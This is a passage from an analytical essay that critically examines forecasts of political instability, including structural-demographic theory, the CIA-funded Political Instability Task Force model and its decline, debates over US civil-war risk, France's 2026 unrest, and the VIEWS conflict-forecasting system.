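| Turchin and Sergey Nefedov, in *Secular Cycles* (2009) | 7 | Wars of the Roses, late medieval France, French Wars of Religion, Russia's Time of Troubles, Russian Revolution, two Roman crises |
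| Other work by Turchin, Nefedov or Korotayev | 6 | American Civil War, present-day United States, present-day Britain, Egypt in 2011, two overviews of older crises |
| Other researchers | 2 | Late Roman Empire, Chartist Britain |

Four people wrote or co-wrote the work behind 19 of the 21 entries. Both researchers who studied Chartist Britain have since published with Turchin. This overlap doesn't make the studies wrong, but the evidence would be more convincing if people with no stake in the result had run some of the tests. In *A review essay on End Times* (2023), Goldstone acknowledges his own stake, calling himself "anything but an objective reviewer" of Turchin's work.

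Turchin and Korotayev concede that Goldstone's early tests had "an element of circularity", because he tested the theory on the same data he had used to construct it. They say most later studies avoid this problem by using new data. New data help, but Turchin and Nefedov already knew that Russia had collapsed into civil war around 1600, and they could choose which records to use as evidence that the pressures had risen beforehand.

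Structural-demographic theory is better tested on cases where it disagrees with a simpler theory, descended from Thomas Malthus, which holds that societies break down when population growth makes people poor. According to Turchin and Korotayev, poverty alone explains neither the start nor the end of Russia's Time of Troubles. They also say that instability continues after living standards recover, until the surplus of elites has gone too. Historians can check this second claim against the records, and the simpler theory does not predict it.

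Researchers have a lot of freedom in how they measure the pressures. Goldstone used real wages and rents to measure popular hardship, while Turchin uses wages relative to GDP per person. For a society in which few people worked for wages, Turchin's colleagues used access to farmland. Each choice is sensible, but having several measures to choose from makes it easier to find hardship before any given crisis.

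In *Crises Averted*, Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) treat the conflict between Rome's patricians and plebeians, from 494 to 287 BCE, as a structural-demographic crisis. They find little sign that the Roman state was short of money, though they warn that the sources are poor. Because the PSI multiplies its three terms, healthy state finances should have held the index down. If a period can count as a structural-demographic crisis without one of the three pressures, cases that contradict the theory become much harder to find.

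### Were peaceful periods tested as carefully?

To show that elite overproduction leads to upheaval, researchers have to look for it in calm societies as well as troubled ones. Goldstone did some of this early on. He found that population grew substantially in the half-century before every major revolution or rebellion between 1500 and 1900. In the quieter periods, from about 1450 to 1550 and from 1660 to 1760, population barely grew in Europe, China and the Ottoman Empire.

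That is the right kind of comparison, but it covers only population growth, not the whole theory. It also doesn't show how often a population grew without a revolution. England's population grew rapidly from the late 18th century, and the country had riots and reforms but no revolution. Turchin and Korotayev's table doesn't include any long peaceful period as a separate case.

The databases have the same problem. Seshat, the Global History Databank, records features of past societies in a standard form, such as their population and whether they had writing. Turchin has worked on it for about 15 years and says in a *261st Special Interview* with a Japanese magazine that its aim is to test rival theories against the same data. Turchin and Daniel Hoyer then drew a second database, CrisisDB, from Seshat. Goldstone describes CrisisDB as covering countries that had entered the crisis phase of the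 theory's cycle.

Estimating how likely high stress is to lead to a crisis requires data on calm periods as well as crises. Suppose historians study 1,000 generations, of which 100 ended in a crisis, and find high stress before 90 of the crises. If 90 of the 900 calm generations also had high stress, the chance of a crisis under high stress is 50%. If 450 of them did, the chance is 17%. A database that contains only the 100 crises would be the same in both cases.

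According to Goldstone, Turchin found that the pattern of rising stress led to revolution, civil war or some other violent breakdown in 75% of past cases. This is a reliable success rate only if researchers first identified every society with high stress and then looked at what happened to it. Societies that avoided a breakdown leave fewer traces, and Hoyer and colleagues acknowledge that crises that never fully materialised are especially hard to identify. They include some, such as a largely non-violent struggle between ruling families in 8th-century Indonesia, but if they missed many others, 75% is too high.

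### How missing evidence can produce a result

Conclusions drawn from Seshat can depend heavily on gaps in its data, as a dispute over a different question shows. In 2019 Whitehouse, François and colleagues, including Turchin, published *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history* in *Nature*. They asked whether belief in gods who punish wrongdoing had helped societies grow large. Using Seshat records for 414 societies, they concluded that such gods usually appeared after societies had become large and complex, and that the belief therefore could not have caused the growth.

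Beheim and colleagues showed in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods* (2021) that about 60% of the values for moralizing gods were missing, and that the original team had entered them as "absent". Many early societies left no writing, so nobody knows what their gods cared about. Treating missing values as absences made moralizing gods seem to arrive late, often around the time a society began to keep records. Without those entries, the finding no longer held.

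The original authors retracted the paper in 2021. They acknowledged a problem with how they had treated the missing data, but said that a new analysis with improved data still supported their conclusion. They published the new analysis separately.

Records of unrest have similar gaps. Hoyer and colleagues measure the severity of a crisis by counting how many of 15 possible outcomes, such as civil war, occurred. If nobody recorded a revolt, or the record was lost, a violent crisis will look mild. Apparent calm in poorly documented societies is equally doubtful.

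### Getting into a crisis and getting out of one

Turchin's team finds that societies enter crises in similar ways but come out of them in very different ways. In *How Do Societies End "End Times"?*, Turchin (2025) compares a society approaching crisis to a heavy ball rolling down a narrow valley that eventually opens out. He writes that the outcomes "appear to be unpredictable".

The 168 crises in Hoyer and colleagues' sample varied widely in their outcomes. During France's Wars of Religion in the late 16th century, a king was assassinated, and several civil wars, famine and disease killed more than three million people. In England after 1819, protesters demanded the vote and better working conditions. Riots broke out and some people died, but Parliament passed reforms and the state survived.

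Even classifying a crisis as mild depends on judgement, however. Hoyer and colleagues end the English crisis in 1838, when campaigners published the People's Charter, which gave the Chartist movement its name and programme. An armed rising at Newport followed in 1839 and a wave of strikes in 1842, so a later end date would make the crisis look worse.

The finding that crises begin in similar ways may be partly a matter of definition. Hoyer and colleagues define a structural-demographic crisis as a period of high stress, in which the state is weakening and more people are ready to use force to change things, so it is not surprising to find high stress at the start of every crisis. The finding that crises end in different ways is stronger because researchers record the outcomes separately.

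Turchin uses the former Soviet countries of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus to show how a country's exit from a crisis can depend on a few people. All three had mass protests between 2011 and 2020. In Russia and Belarus, the army and senior officials stayed loyal and the protests faded within a year. In Ukraine, the elites split and the president fled. Turchin now thinks that parties, movements and their leaders can change the outcome once a society reaches the crisis point, but he presents this as a hypothesis he has yet to test.

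The theory also doesn't give a reliable duration. Turchin and Korotayev wrote in 2020 that periods of heightened instability have a median length of 10 to 15 years. By 2025 Turchin wrote that most societies go through many decades of disunity before they emerge from crisis. The two estimates may describe different things, but a government planning for the next decade would need to know which one applies.

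Hoyer and colleagues state that structural-demographic theory does not specify the form or severity of a crisis, which limits what it could contribute to a forecast about AI. Even if AI clearly lowered relative wages and left more graduates without the careers they expected, we could not use the theory to predict whether demonstrations or a civil war would follow.

### Britain, Egypt, Japan and Chile

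Studies of present-day countries can include real forecasts, but most of these studies came out after the events they are best known for explaining.

**Britain.** Ortmans, Mazzeo and colleagues, including Korotayev, published a British version of the model in 2017 in a special issue of *Cliodynamics*, the *25th Anniversary Publication of Goldstone's Revolution and Rebellion*. They forecast growing social and political instability into the 2020s. In 2020, Turchin and Korotayev concluded that the American and British models had both "accurately predicted future dynamics". For Britain this can't be right, because unrest was already rising well before the British model came out. A fair test would use counts of unrest from 2018 onwards. The anti-immigration riots in English towns in the summer of 2024 would count in the model's favour, but one summer of riots isn't enough to show a trend.

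**Egypt.** Korotayev and Julia Zinkina published their analysis of the Egyptian revolution in 2011, after President Hosni Mubarak had fallen, so it is an explanation and cannot be scored as a forecast. Egypt is also an awkward case because the PSI leaves out influences from abroad, such as world food prices and the uprising in Tunisia a few weeks earlier. Goldstone does credit the demographer Richard Cincotta with a related forecast. Two years before the uprisings, Cincotta used a theory based on the age structure of populations to forecast instability and moves towards democracy in the Arab world.

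*A Structural-Demographic Analysis of Japan* (Orlandi and Turchin, 2025) comes closest to a proper test. It tracks political stress from the 1990s to the present and projects it to 2050. Orlandi and Turchin plan to check their predictions in ten years, so the forecast can't be scored yet. They also compare the theory's causes of instability with those proposed by other theories. Japan is a good choice because it has had little unrest in recent decades, and a theory of upheaval should also be able to explain calm. The study's weakness is that it projects several scenarios, which depend on what the government does. By 2035 one of them may look right simply because there were several to choose from. To prevent this, Orlandi and Turchin would have to fix in advance how they will decide which scenario Japan followed.

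In October 2019, Chile had its largest upheaval since the return of democracy. *A study of the dynamics of Chilean political instability* (2024) traces it to elite overproduction and stagnating relative incomes, and says that the theory "was able to predict" three periods of tension, the first in the late 1960s. Here "predict" means that the model fits past events. Ascui Gac also models Chilean unrest in *Hypotheses Testing for the Structural-Demographic Model for Political Instability and Social Unrest*, using a 2020 version of the theory. Turchin's own analysis of contemporary Chile, dated 8 November 2026 in his list of *Books, Essays, and Current Writing*, is less than a month old. It can't count as a forecast of the 2019 upheaval, and it is too early to score anything it implies about the years ahead.

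So none of the four countries has a successful forecast that researchers published in advance and scored on later data. The British model should be the first to give a result.

### A rival forecast from Oxford

Turchin's best-known forecasts cover rich Western countries. Zeng, Blank and Schroeder, in *Using AI to model future societal instability* (2025), include China and India as well as the United States and Sweden. Unlike Turchin, they expect trouble to come from aging populations. They argue that fewer workers will have to pay for more pensions and health care, and that governments will struggle to raise taxes or borrow enough to cover the difference.

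| Country | Projected fall in working-age share of population by 2050 | Forecast for 2029–2050 |
|---|---|---|
| China | About 15 percentage points from its 2010 peak | Fiscal crisis |
| United States | At most about 4 points | Stable, but higher spending may need political will |
| India | About 2 points | Probably needs more tax revenue |
| Sweden | About 2 points | Stable |

Zeng and colleagues took the ratio of government revenue to spending over the last three years of their data and extended it in a straight line to 2050. Because the ratio had been fairly steady, the lines are nearly flat, which makes this close to a no-change forecast. Their prediction of a crisis in China comes instead from their argument that the shrinking workforce will push the country off its projected line.

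Zeng and colleagues then gave the data to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in December 2023 and asked it for a projection. They say its answer overlaps with theirs, but its figures for China don't show a worsening crisis. Claude projected that revenue would fall from 26% to 23% of GDP and spending from 35% to 31%, so revenue would cover about 74% of spending in both years. It also projected a slight rise in India's working-age share, whereas the United Nations projections they used show a slight fall. The agreement is only partial, and a language model's agreement with the people who prompted it is weak support in any case.

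Zeng and colleagues also dispute Turchin's central mechanism. They point out that groups with high status and low pay have existed for a long time without destabilising politics. They think that a surplus of degrees, combined with automation, could leave middle-class people without jobs and lead to a dramatic political shift, but they leave education out of their model. They argue that if Turchin is right about elites, China should be in even greater danger than the United States, because the share of Chinese adults with higher education is rising steeply.

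Both theories therefore give reasons to expect trouble in China, so a Chinese crisis alone would not show which was right. The United States is a better test, since Turchin sees a revolution under way there and Zeng and colleagues expect stability. But they define instability as political tension or a major change of political direction, which is much milder than what Turchin has in mind. They also give no probabilities and no threshold for a "fiscal crisis". Their suggestion that social scientists register competing predictions in advance is a good remedy.

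### France in October 2026

France had a wave of protest and violence in the autumn of 2026. In *France's Youth Protests Are Ushering in a New Era*, published by Verso, the political scientist Samuel Hayat describes a high-school student movement of unprecedented size that began a few weeks before Saturday 17 October. Activists, who now choose a date every autumn to revive the Yellow Vests protest movement of 2018–19, had picked that day. Instead it became the peak of the youth revolt, with serious violence in Paris.

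Damon (2026), in *Émeutes et pauvreté*, reports that insured losses from the October violence could reach €1.2 billion. Insured losses were €800 million for the 2023 riots, which followed the death of a teenager named Nahel, and €230 million for the Yellow Vest protests. These amounts exclude uninsured damage and lost trade.

French commentators turned to Turchin within days. *L'Express* published an interview about his "shock predictions" on 19 October, an editorial in *Le Point* the next day used his three pressures to explain the violence, and *Le Figaro* drew "lessons" from him on 22 October. *Le chaos qui vient* (2026), on the blog La voie de l'épée, discussed his book *End Times* under its French title. The timing was also partly due to the recent French translation of Turchin's *War and Peace and War*, a book about the rise and fall of empires. The *L'Express* interview was tied to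 its publication.

On 30 October *Le Monde* reported sociologists' objections to this explanation, under a headline saying that the elite overproduction thesis misses what young people are angry about. The objection has some force because the movement included high-school students, who are too young to have graduated from university and missed out on the careers they expected, and too young to count towards the PSI's youth measure. Hayat thinks they were demanding that the authorities who ignored them treat them as members of the political community.

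Damon questions the link with hardship, another of Turchin's three pressures. Many poor districts and large areas of the countryside stayed quiet. Riots are also not most frequent in Europe's poorest countries. According to figures Damon cites from *The Economist*, two thirds of European riots since the start of 2026 were in France. He attributes riots to a mixture of triggers, imitation, conflict with institutions and the chance to loot, and argues that riots cause poverty more reliably than the reverse. This counts against any simple rule that poverty leads to riots, but less against Turchin, who also thinks that hardship alone is not enough.

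Turchin does not appear to have published an earlier forecast that named France, a period and a measure of unrest. The 2010 letter covered Western Europe only as a whole and up to 2020, and there was still no model fitted to France by 2020. In July 2025 Turchin warned in *Le Point* that spiralling debt had twice ended in revolution and bankruptcy, but he did not give a dated forecast. He published a post about France on 12 October 2026, when the students had already been protesting for weeks.

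A forecast of unrest in France would also need to beat the base rate. Damon's examples alone include three waves in nine years, which began in 2018, 2023 and 2026. If such waves start at random in one year out of three, the chance of at least one in any three-year period is about 70%, so in 2023 someone could have forecast another wave within three years without any theory.

Turchin sets a stricter standard for forecasts than the commentators who credited him. In *The Structural-Demographic State of America* (2025), he writes that journalists often ask him what will happen in their country, and he has to explain that his method is not prophecy. He says a forecast needs a computational model that turns the theory's assumptions into precise quantitative predictions.

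## The Political Instability Task Force model and its later decline

The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) funded the project that produced the best-known computational model of instability onsets. King and Zeng (2001), in *Improving Forecasts of State Failure*, date the project to 1994, when Vice President Al Gore asked for a way to forecast which states would fail. Academics working as consultants ran it, first as the State Failure Task Force and later as the Political Instability Task Force. Jack Goldstone, who founded structural-demographic theory, was the lead author of its main published model (Goldstone et al. 2010), but the model has little in common with that theory.

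### One score for many kinds of crisis

The researchers found 141 very different episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003. Forty-four were adverse regime changes on their own, such as a bloodless coup against an elected government. Another 13 were ethnic wars, 12 were revolutionary wars and one was an isolated mass killing by a state. The other 71 combined several types, because the researchers merged events in the same country that overlapped or came less than five years apart. About a third of all episodes were in sub-Saharan Africa.

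Goldstone and colleagues measured regime changes using Polity, a data set that scores countries each year from −10 (most autocratic) to +10 (most democratic). A fall of six points or more within three years counts as an adverse regime change.

The task force's researchers had expected to need a different model for each kind of crisis. Instead, the same few variables predicted civil wars and, slightly better, regime changes. Using one model is convenient, but a high score does not indicate which kind of crisis to expect.

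### Comparing each crisis with three calm countries

Goldstone and colleagues compared each country in crisis with several similar stable ones, much as medical researchers who study rare illnesses often compare each patient with several similar healthy people. They set aside 24 episodes that lacked reliable data from two years earlier, mostly because the state was newly independent. They matched each of the remaining 117 with three stable cases from the same region and year. For an African country whose crisis began in 1969, for example, they picked three African countries at random from those that stayed calm from at least 1965 to 1971. They then compared all four countries as they had been in 1967, and this two-year gap gives the model its lead time.

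The task force started with a long list of candidate variables and kept the four that best separated the crises from the calm cases. The most powerful is regime type, which it built from two parts of the Polity data: how openly a country chooses its chief executive and how freely people compete in politics.

| Regime type | Description | Odds of an onset, relative to a full autocracy |
|---|---|---|
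| Full autocracy | No real contest for the top office, and suppressed participation | 1 |
| Full democracy | Free and fair elections, and open, well-established participation | 2.7 (not reliably different from 1) |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | Competitive elections, but with flaws in the voting or in participation | 6.2 |
| Partial autocracy | Either competitive elections or substantial participation, but not both | 6.4 |
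| Partial democracy with factionalism | Competitive elections, but uncompromising, winner-take-all politics | 36.9 |

The researchers' examples of factionalism are Venezuela in the early 2000s and Thailand before its 2006 coup.

The second variable is infant mortality. A country at the 75th percentile worldwide has nearly seven times the odds of instability of a country at the 25th. Having four or more neighbours with armed conflicts multiplies the odds by 22, but this estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 3 to 142. The fourth variable, state discrimination against a minority, roughly doubles the odds of instability in general and triples the odds of civil war.

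These are odds ratios, and a large ratio can still mean a small risk. If a full autocracy had a 0.2% chance of an onset in a given year, a factional partial democracy with the same infant mortality, neighbours and treatment of minorities would have about a 7% chance.

### Why 80% accuracy did not mean 80% reliable warnings

The model correctly classified 80% of the onsets and 82% of the stable cases in a sample where one case in four was a crisis. Crises are much rarer in the world as a whole, so a far smaller share of the model's crisis predictions were correct worldwide than in the sample.

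| | Matched sample | All eligible countries, 1995–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases followed by an onset | 117 of 468 (25%) | 21 of 1,246 (1.7%) |
| Onsets flagged | 94 (80%) | 18 (86%) |
| Stable cases wrongly flagged | 64 (18%) | 233 (19%) |
| Alarms that were right | 94 of 158 (59%) | 18 of 251 (7%) |
| Riskiest tenth followed by an onset | 87% | About 11% |

The last row is the easiest to misread. In the test on all countries, the riskiest tenth contained about 125 country-years and 14 onsets, or 11%. The much higher figure that Goldstone and colleagues report, 87%, is the share of cases in the riskiest tenth of the sample that had an onset two years later. An 11% risk is still serious, since it would add up to about 45% over five years if it continued. The researchers themselves estimate that almost half of the countries entering the top tenth have an onset within that time.

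The Task Force had made this mistake in its own early forecasts. In the blog post *State Failure*, Gary King recalls that it reported a 0.72 probability of state failure in Brazil without correcting for the way it had chosen its sample. The correction is simple:

true odds = sample odds × (odds of an onset in the world ÷ odds of an onset in the sample)

A probability of 0.72 means odds of 2.57. Base rates of 1.9% in the world and 25% in the sample mean odds of 0.0194 and 0.333, so the true odds are 2.57 × (0.0194 ÷ 0.333), or about 0.15, which is a probability of 13%. These base rates come from the 2010 study, so 13% illustrates the size of the error and is not a corrected forecast for Brazil. Goldstone and colleagues adopted King and Zeng's correction for the 2010 model.

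### The test on 1995–2004

Goldstone and colleagues then simulated the forecasts an analyst could have made with the model starting in 1994. They estimated its coefficients from data up to that year, ranked countries using their 1993 figures, and checked which ones had an onset of instability in 1995. Then they added the 1995 data, re-estimated the coefficients and forecast 1996, repeating the process through 2004. They left out countries with fewer than 500,000 people, states less than two years old and countries already in a crisis.

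Of the 21 onsets, 18 were in countries that the model ranked in the riskiest fifth, and none was in the safest two fifths, which is impressive for a model with four variables. Neural networks, a more complicated method, did not do substantially better. Forecasting four years ahead instead of two lowered accuracy on the matched sample only to about 75%.

However, the analyst in 1994 could not have had this model, because the researchers chose its four variables and regime categories using data up to 2003, although they re-estimated the coefficients each year. Seventeen of the 21 onsets were in the data set they used to make those choices. The other four, in Guinea, Iran, Thailand and Yemen, came from a later update, and the model put three of them in the riskiest fifth. That is a good result, but four cases are far too few to establish an accuracy rate.

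### What happened in later years

Later data made a better test possible. *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) reassessed the model and found that its predictive power varied a lot between periods. It was highest in 1995–2004, the decade Goldstone and colleagues had used for their test, and relatively poor in more recent years.

Bowlsby and colleagues found that the Arab uprisings do not fully explain the model's decline. The uprisings were an obvious candidate because they surprised almost everyone and broke out in autocracies, and full autocracies are the safest regimes in the model.

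They found similar problems with two other models. One, by Erica Chenoweth and Jay Ulfelder, predicts the start of nonviolent uprisings. Chenoweth also worked on the retest, so she was partly criticizing her own research. The other, by Håvard Hegre and colleagues, predicts both the start and the continuation of armed conflict. It was also unstable, even though continuing wars are easier to predict than new ones.

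### Why did the model get worse?

Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time. A model that treats partial democracies as the main danger may have worked well in the 1990s because the end of the Cold War had just produced many of them. In the 2010s, more of the instability came from mass protests against long-established autocrats.

The causes may also have stayed the same, with the model leaving some of them out. Omitting a variable might have made little difference in the 1990s, when it moved together with regime type, and much more later, when it no longer did. This is hard to distinguish from a change in the causes themselves. Researchers could test it by looking for a variable that makes the model work equally well in every decade, but they would then need another decade of data to check that the variable did more than improve the fit to the old data.

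The original test may also have covered a decade that happened to suit the model. Goldstone and colleagues reasonably chose 1995–2004 because it was the most recent period they had, but they had also used most of that decade's crises to design the model. The test also included only 21 onsets, few enough for luck to affect the result.

Luck and overfitting probably inflated the original score, but they can't easily explain why three models, built by different teams for different kinds of event, were all unstable. Changing causes explain that better. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to forecast the effects of AI, because a model fitted to past crises is least reliable when something new starts to cause them.

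### Does "factionalism" already include violence?

The model's strongest predictor depends on whether the Polity coders judge a country's politics to be factional. Their handbook describes such politics as "intense, hostile, and frequently violent" and adds that extreme cases may involve rival governments and civil war. Vreeland (2008) argues in *The Effect of Political Regime on Civil War* that a strong link between these categories and civil war is therefore unsurprising. If a country gets the label partly because people are already killing each other over politics, using the label to predict violence is partly circular.

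Goldstone and colleagues tested the objection by adding separate measures of protest and civil violence to the model. If "factionalism" were only another name for existing unrest, its effect should have shrunk. It barely changed, and the model was no more accurate than before. They concluded that the label describes politics in which rival elites refuse to compromise, not the violence itself.

That answers the narrow objection well, but hindsight could still have biased the scores. Polity's coders assigned many of the historical scores years afterwards, when they knew which countries had collapsed. A coder who knows that a coup followed may be quicker to describe the politics before it as factional. Adding a count of riots doesn't remove that bias. A fair test would use only scores published before the outcome was known.

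The two projects also share staff. Monty Marshall has directed Polity and been a senior consultant to the Task Force since 1998, according to the Center for Systemic Peace's *Our People*. He also co-authored the 2010 model. There is no sign that he adjusted scores to help the model, but he is not a neutral source for its main input.

### No place for jobs or technology

None of the four variables measures technology or employment. Goldstone and colleagues did test a range of economic conditions, including income, growth, inflation and inequality, and found that none improved the forecasts once the four variables were in the model. The only labour-market measure in their published list is the share of workers in agriculture, which also made no difference. (The list is a selection, so they may have tried others.)

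The results are also a problem for structural-demographic theory. Adding the share of people living in cities, the share who are young or the share with higher education did not improve the model, although the first two are part of Turchin's stress index. A defender of the theory could reply that such pressures build up over decades, so they would not show which of several similar countries will break down two years from now.

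The researchers concluded that political institutions matter more than economic conditions. The evidence supports this for the crises they studied, although their model includes infant mortality, which also reflects poverty. But this doesn't show that a large loss of jobs to AI would be harmless, because nothing like it happened in their data. Their matching method would also have hidden part of the effect of any worldwide shock, because they compared each country in crisis with calm countries in the same region and year, which the shock would have affected too.

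The model would therefore detect AI-driven upheaval only after it had changed one of the model's variables, most likely by making politics more factional. By then, anyone reading the news would already know about the upheaval.

### Applying the model to the United States

When Goldstone and colleagues published the model, they classed every member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes the United States, as a full democracy. That changed in 2016, when the Center for Systemic Peace, which produces Polity, reclassified American political competition as factional. The country's score fell only to +8, still well inside the democratic range, but the center says the change in this one code put the United States at high risk of instability under the Task Force model. The score dropped to +5 in 2020, just below the line for a democracy, and returned to +8 in 2021.

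Barbara Walter, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who joined the Task Force in 2017, brought this to a wide audience with her 2022 book *How Civil Wars Start*. In WNYC Studios' *A New Civil War in America?*, she says that the CIA may not legally study the United States, that the Task Force never discussed the country, and that she decided on her own to apply the model to it. She describes two warning signs that together put a country on a watch list: a partly democratic, partly autocratic government, known as an anocracy, and political parties organised around race, religion or ethnicity.

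Walter's version is simpler than the published model. She told the National Press Foundation that analysts had picked out two factors as the most important of 38. The other two variables in the 2010 model suggest lower risk for the United States, which has low infant mortality by world standards and only two land neighbours, so it can't have four in conflict. Goldstone and colleagues had dropped "anocracy" as a category because it lumps together regimes with very different risks. Their definition of factions includes groups formed around any narrow interest, not only ethnicity. Under the published model, the United States entered the riskiest category in 2016, whereas in Walter's version it became an anocracy only in 2020.

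We also learn little about the size of a country's risk from knowing that it is in the riskiest category. The odds of an onset are about 14 times as high for a factional partial democracy as for a full democracy. If a rich, stable democracy starts with a 0.1% yearly chance of an onset, becoming a factional partial democracy raises it to about 1.4%. If it starts at 0.5%, the chance rises to about 6.5%. We can't use the model to determine which starting point is right, because so few rich democracies have had an onset.

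Several specialists think talk of civil war is misplaced. One is Jay Ulfelder, a former research director of the Task Force and a co-author of the 2010 model. In Harvard Gazette's *We don't need a civil war to be in serious trouble* (2022), he said that such wars almost never start in wealthy democracies, with Northern Ireland a rare exception. He was more worried about intimidation and small-scale violence. Blattman (2022), in *The United States is not headed for civil war*, likewise thought sporadic street violence was possible but an insurgency like Northern Ireland's was unlikely.

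Benjamin Jensen and Joseph Young go further in CSIS's *Is the United States Headed Toward a Civil War?*, written after the murder of Charlie Kirk in 2025. They call the risk "negligible" because the usual causes, such as low income, a weak state and terrain where rebels can hide, are largely absent. Their argument relies on the kind of model that Goldstone and colleagues had tested and outperformed. A leading rival model, using variables such as income, population and mountains, classified about 71% of cases correctly, compared with 82% for the Task Force model. Still, Jensen and Young have good reason to cite wealth, which matters in the rival model and is measured indirectly in the Task Force model through infant mortality.

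Walter and her critics disagree partly because they define civil war differently. She means scattered militias using bombings and guerrilla tactics, whereas they mean a sustained fight between organised forces with at least 1,000 deaths. She is also more cautious about timing than the headlines suggest. In KPBS's *San Diego political expert details steps* (2025), she says she does not expect a civil war in the near future, but that the risk grows every year the two conditions last. Like other forecasts of pressure that set no deadline, hers is very hard to prove wrong.

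Anjali Dayal, Alexandra Stark and Megan Stewart raise a different concern in their War on the Rocks article, *Warnings of 'Civil War' Risk Harming Efforts Against Political Violence*. They cite research showing that people who overestimate their rivals' support for violence become more willing to support it themselves. If so, a widely publicised forecast of civil war could make one slightly more likely. Forecasts of riots over AI layoffs could have the same effect.

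The argument over civil war has also distracted attention from adverse regime change, which appears from the model to be the greater danger. Compared with a full autocracy, a factional partial democracy has about 29 times the odds of civil war but 157 times the odds of an adverse regime change. Walter herself told KPBS that the prospect of dictatorship is what keeps her up at night.

That forecast has arguably already come true, but it can't count as an independent success because the Center for Systemic Peace decided both that the United States was at high risk and that the crisis had arrived. The Center cut the American score to 0 on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, and recorded a "presidential coup" and an adverse regime change. Under the model's definitions, that eight-point fall marks the onset of instability. Other raters see a steep but less drastic decline.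 V-Dem, a Swedish institute that rates democracies, moved the United States from 20th to 51st place in its 2026 report and still classes it as an electoral democracy.

Those V-Dem figures appear in Armitage's *Scored on the CIA's Instability Model* (2026), a September newsletter essay that puts the United States in the highest-risk category and uses the result to argue for leaving the Union. The next day, Crosscheck's *Did the CIA's Instability Model Put the US in the Highest-Risk Category* (2026) rated the headline claim "Mixed". The country had met the model's highest-risk criteria in 2020, but academics, not the CIA, had done the scoring. Neither the essay's headline nor the rating settles whether the model still works, which matters more given its decline.

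### The model in 2026

The model is now difficult to run as published. The Center for Systemic Peace says its US government funding through the Task Force ended on 29 February 2020, after a Task Force consultant had developed a way to produce Polity scores automatically. The center has since held back or delayed its updates, and its public Polity data stop in 2018. It still announces scores for the United States, but a forecaster needs scores for every country. George Mason University, which hosted the Task Force's public pages, now labels several of them "Archived". It is unclear whether the CIA still runs a version of the model internally.

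Researchers continue to look for replacements. *A Probabilistic Measure of State Fragility* (Margalef, 2026) uses machine learning to estimate the chance of state failure in 160 countries, and finds that political and institutional factors are the main predictors. That fits the 2010 result, but the paper's definition of failure includes weak institutions, so the finding is partly circular.

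## Monthly forecasts of armed conflict and their public tests

The Task Force model gave each country a yearly risk of some kind of crisis. The Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS) instead forecasts how many people will die in armed conflict each month. PRIO and Uppsala University run it under Håvard Hegre, whose forecasts from 2011 held up reasonably well when PRIO later retested them. The VIEWS team publishes its forecasts and has twice invited other researchers to compete at the same task, so outsiders can check how much better these methods are than simple guesses.

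### How VIEWS works

VIEWS covers only state-based conflict, which it defines as a conflict over government or territory in which at least one side, such as an army or a police force, has ties to a government. The death counts come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which relies mostly on news reports.

VIEWS makes forecasts for whole countries worldwide and for small squares of land in Africa and the Middle East. Each square measures half a degree of latitude by half a degree of longitude, or about 55 km on each side near the equator. Every month VIEWS issues new forecasts for up to three years ahead.

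According to the VIEWS documentation, the team combines a collection of smaller models, each with its own inputs and algorithm, into one forecast. One model might rely on recent deaths nearby and another on political institutions, so their errors can partly cancel out. PRIO (2025) lists the inputs as past violence, social and economic indicators, climate, geography and political institutions, all from open data. VIEWS's *Model Directory* dates the current version, fatalities003, to November 2025. The team released forecasts from the previous version at the same time so users could compare the two.

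For 2026, VIEWS forecast 28,300 deaths in Ukraine, 7,700 in Israel and the Palestinian territories, and 4,300 in Sudan. When PRIO announced these figures, recorded deaths in Ukraine for 2025 had already reached 59,600. The Ukraine forecast is lower partly because it averages over possible outcomes, including an end to the war. PRIO also says VIEWS forecasts tend to be conservative.

PRIO calls the system's record strong because it identified six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven of the ten in 2024. Those results are hard to judge without a baseline, because long wars keep the same countries near the top. PRIO doesn't report how many of each year's ten were also on the previous year's list.

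*The geometry of conflict* (2026) illustrates the problem with forecasts for the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. The VIEWS map looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's deaths. It predicted more than seven deaths in 19 squares, while a rival model, ShapeFinder, predicted that many in 8. Deaths actually exceeded seven in 7 squares. ShapeFinder's developers chose the example, so it doesn't show how common the error is.

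### New wars are harder to predict than continuing ones

Suppose that 20 of 100 countries are at war. The next year, 18 of those wars continue, and war breaks out in 2 of the 80 peaceful countries. Someone who predicted no change would be right about 96 countries and identify 18 of the second year's 20 wars, but miss both new ones.

Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well a model predicts outbreaks. For example, Mueller and Rauh's model based only on past violence ranked countries very well overall but was not reliably better than guessing among the long-peaceful ones. Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre (2022) write in *The Results of a Prediction Competition* that a decade of research has brought great progress in predicting whether wars will continue, but they still describe useful conflict prediction as daunting.

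Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025) explain in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* why outbreaks of violence are so hard to predict. Conditions such as poverty change too slowly to show when violence will start. Past violence is often the only input that varies from month to month and place to place, so models depend heavily on it. As a result, forecasting systems are better at finding dangerous places than at predicting when fighting will break out. In one grid square in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, Mittermaier and colleagues' own model put the chance of any deaths below 1%, but a significant number of people died.

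### The competition on changes in violence

The VIEWS team designed its first competition to test forecasts on this harder task. *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* (Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi, 2022) reports entries from 15 teams. By the end of September 2020, the teams submitted forecasts of changes in the number of deaths in African countries, or in squares within them, for each month from October 2020 to March 2021.

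The main score was the mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between predicted and actual change. The organisers measured change on a logarithmic scale, on which a rise from 0 to 10 deaths counts about as much as one from 10 to 100. Felix Ettensperger won at the country level with a score of 0.656, ahead of Mueller and Rauh with 0.732. Vito D'Orazio and Yu Lin won for the small squares with 0.025. The score for the squares is much lower because most of them had no deaths before or after, which also makes "no change" a very good guess.

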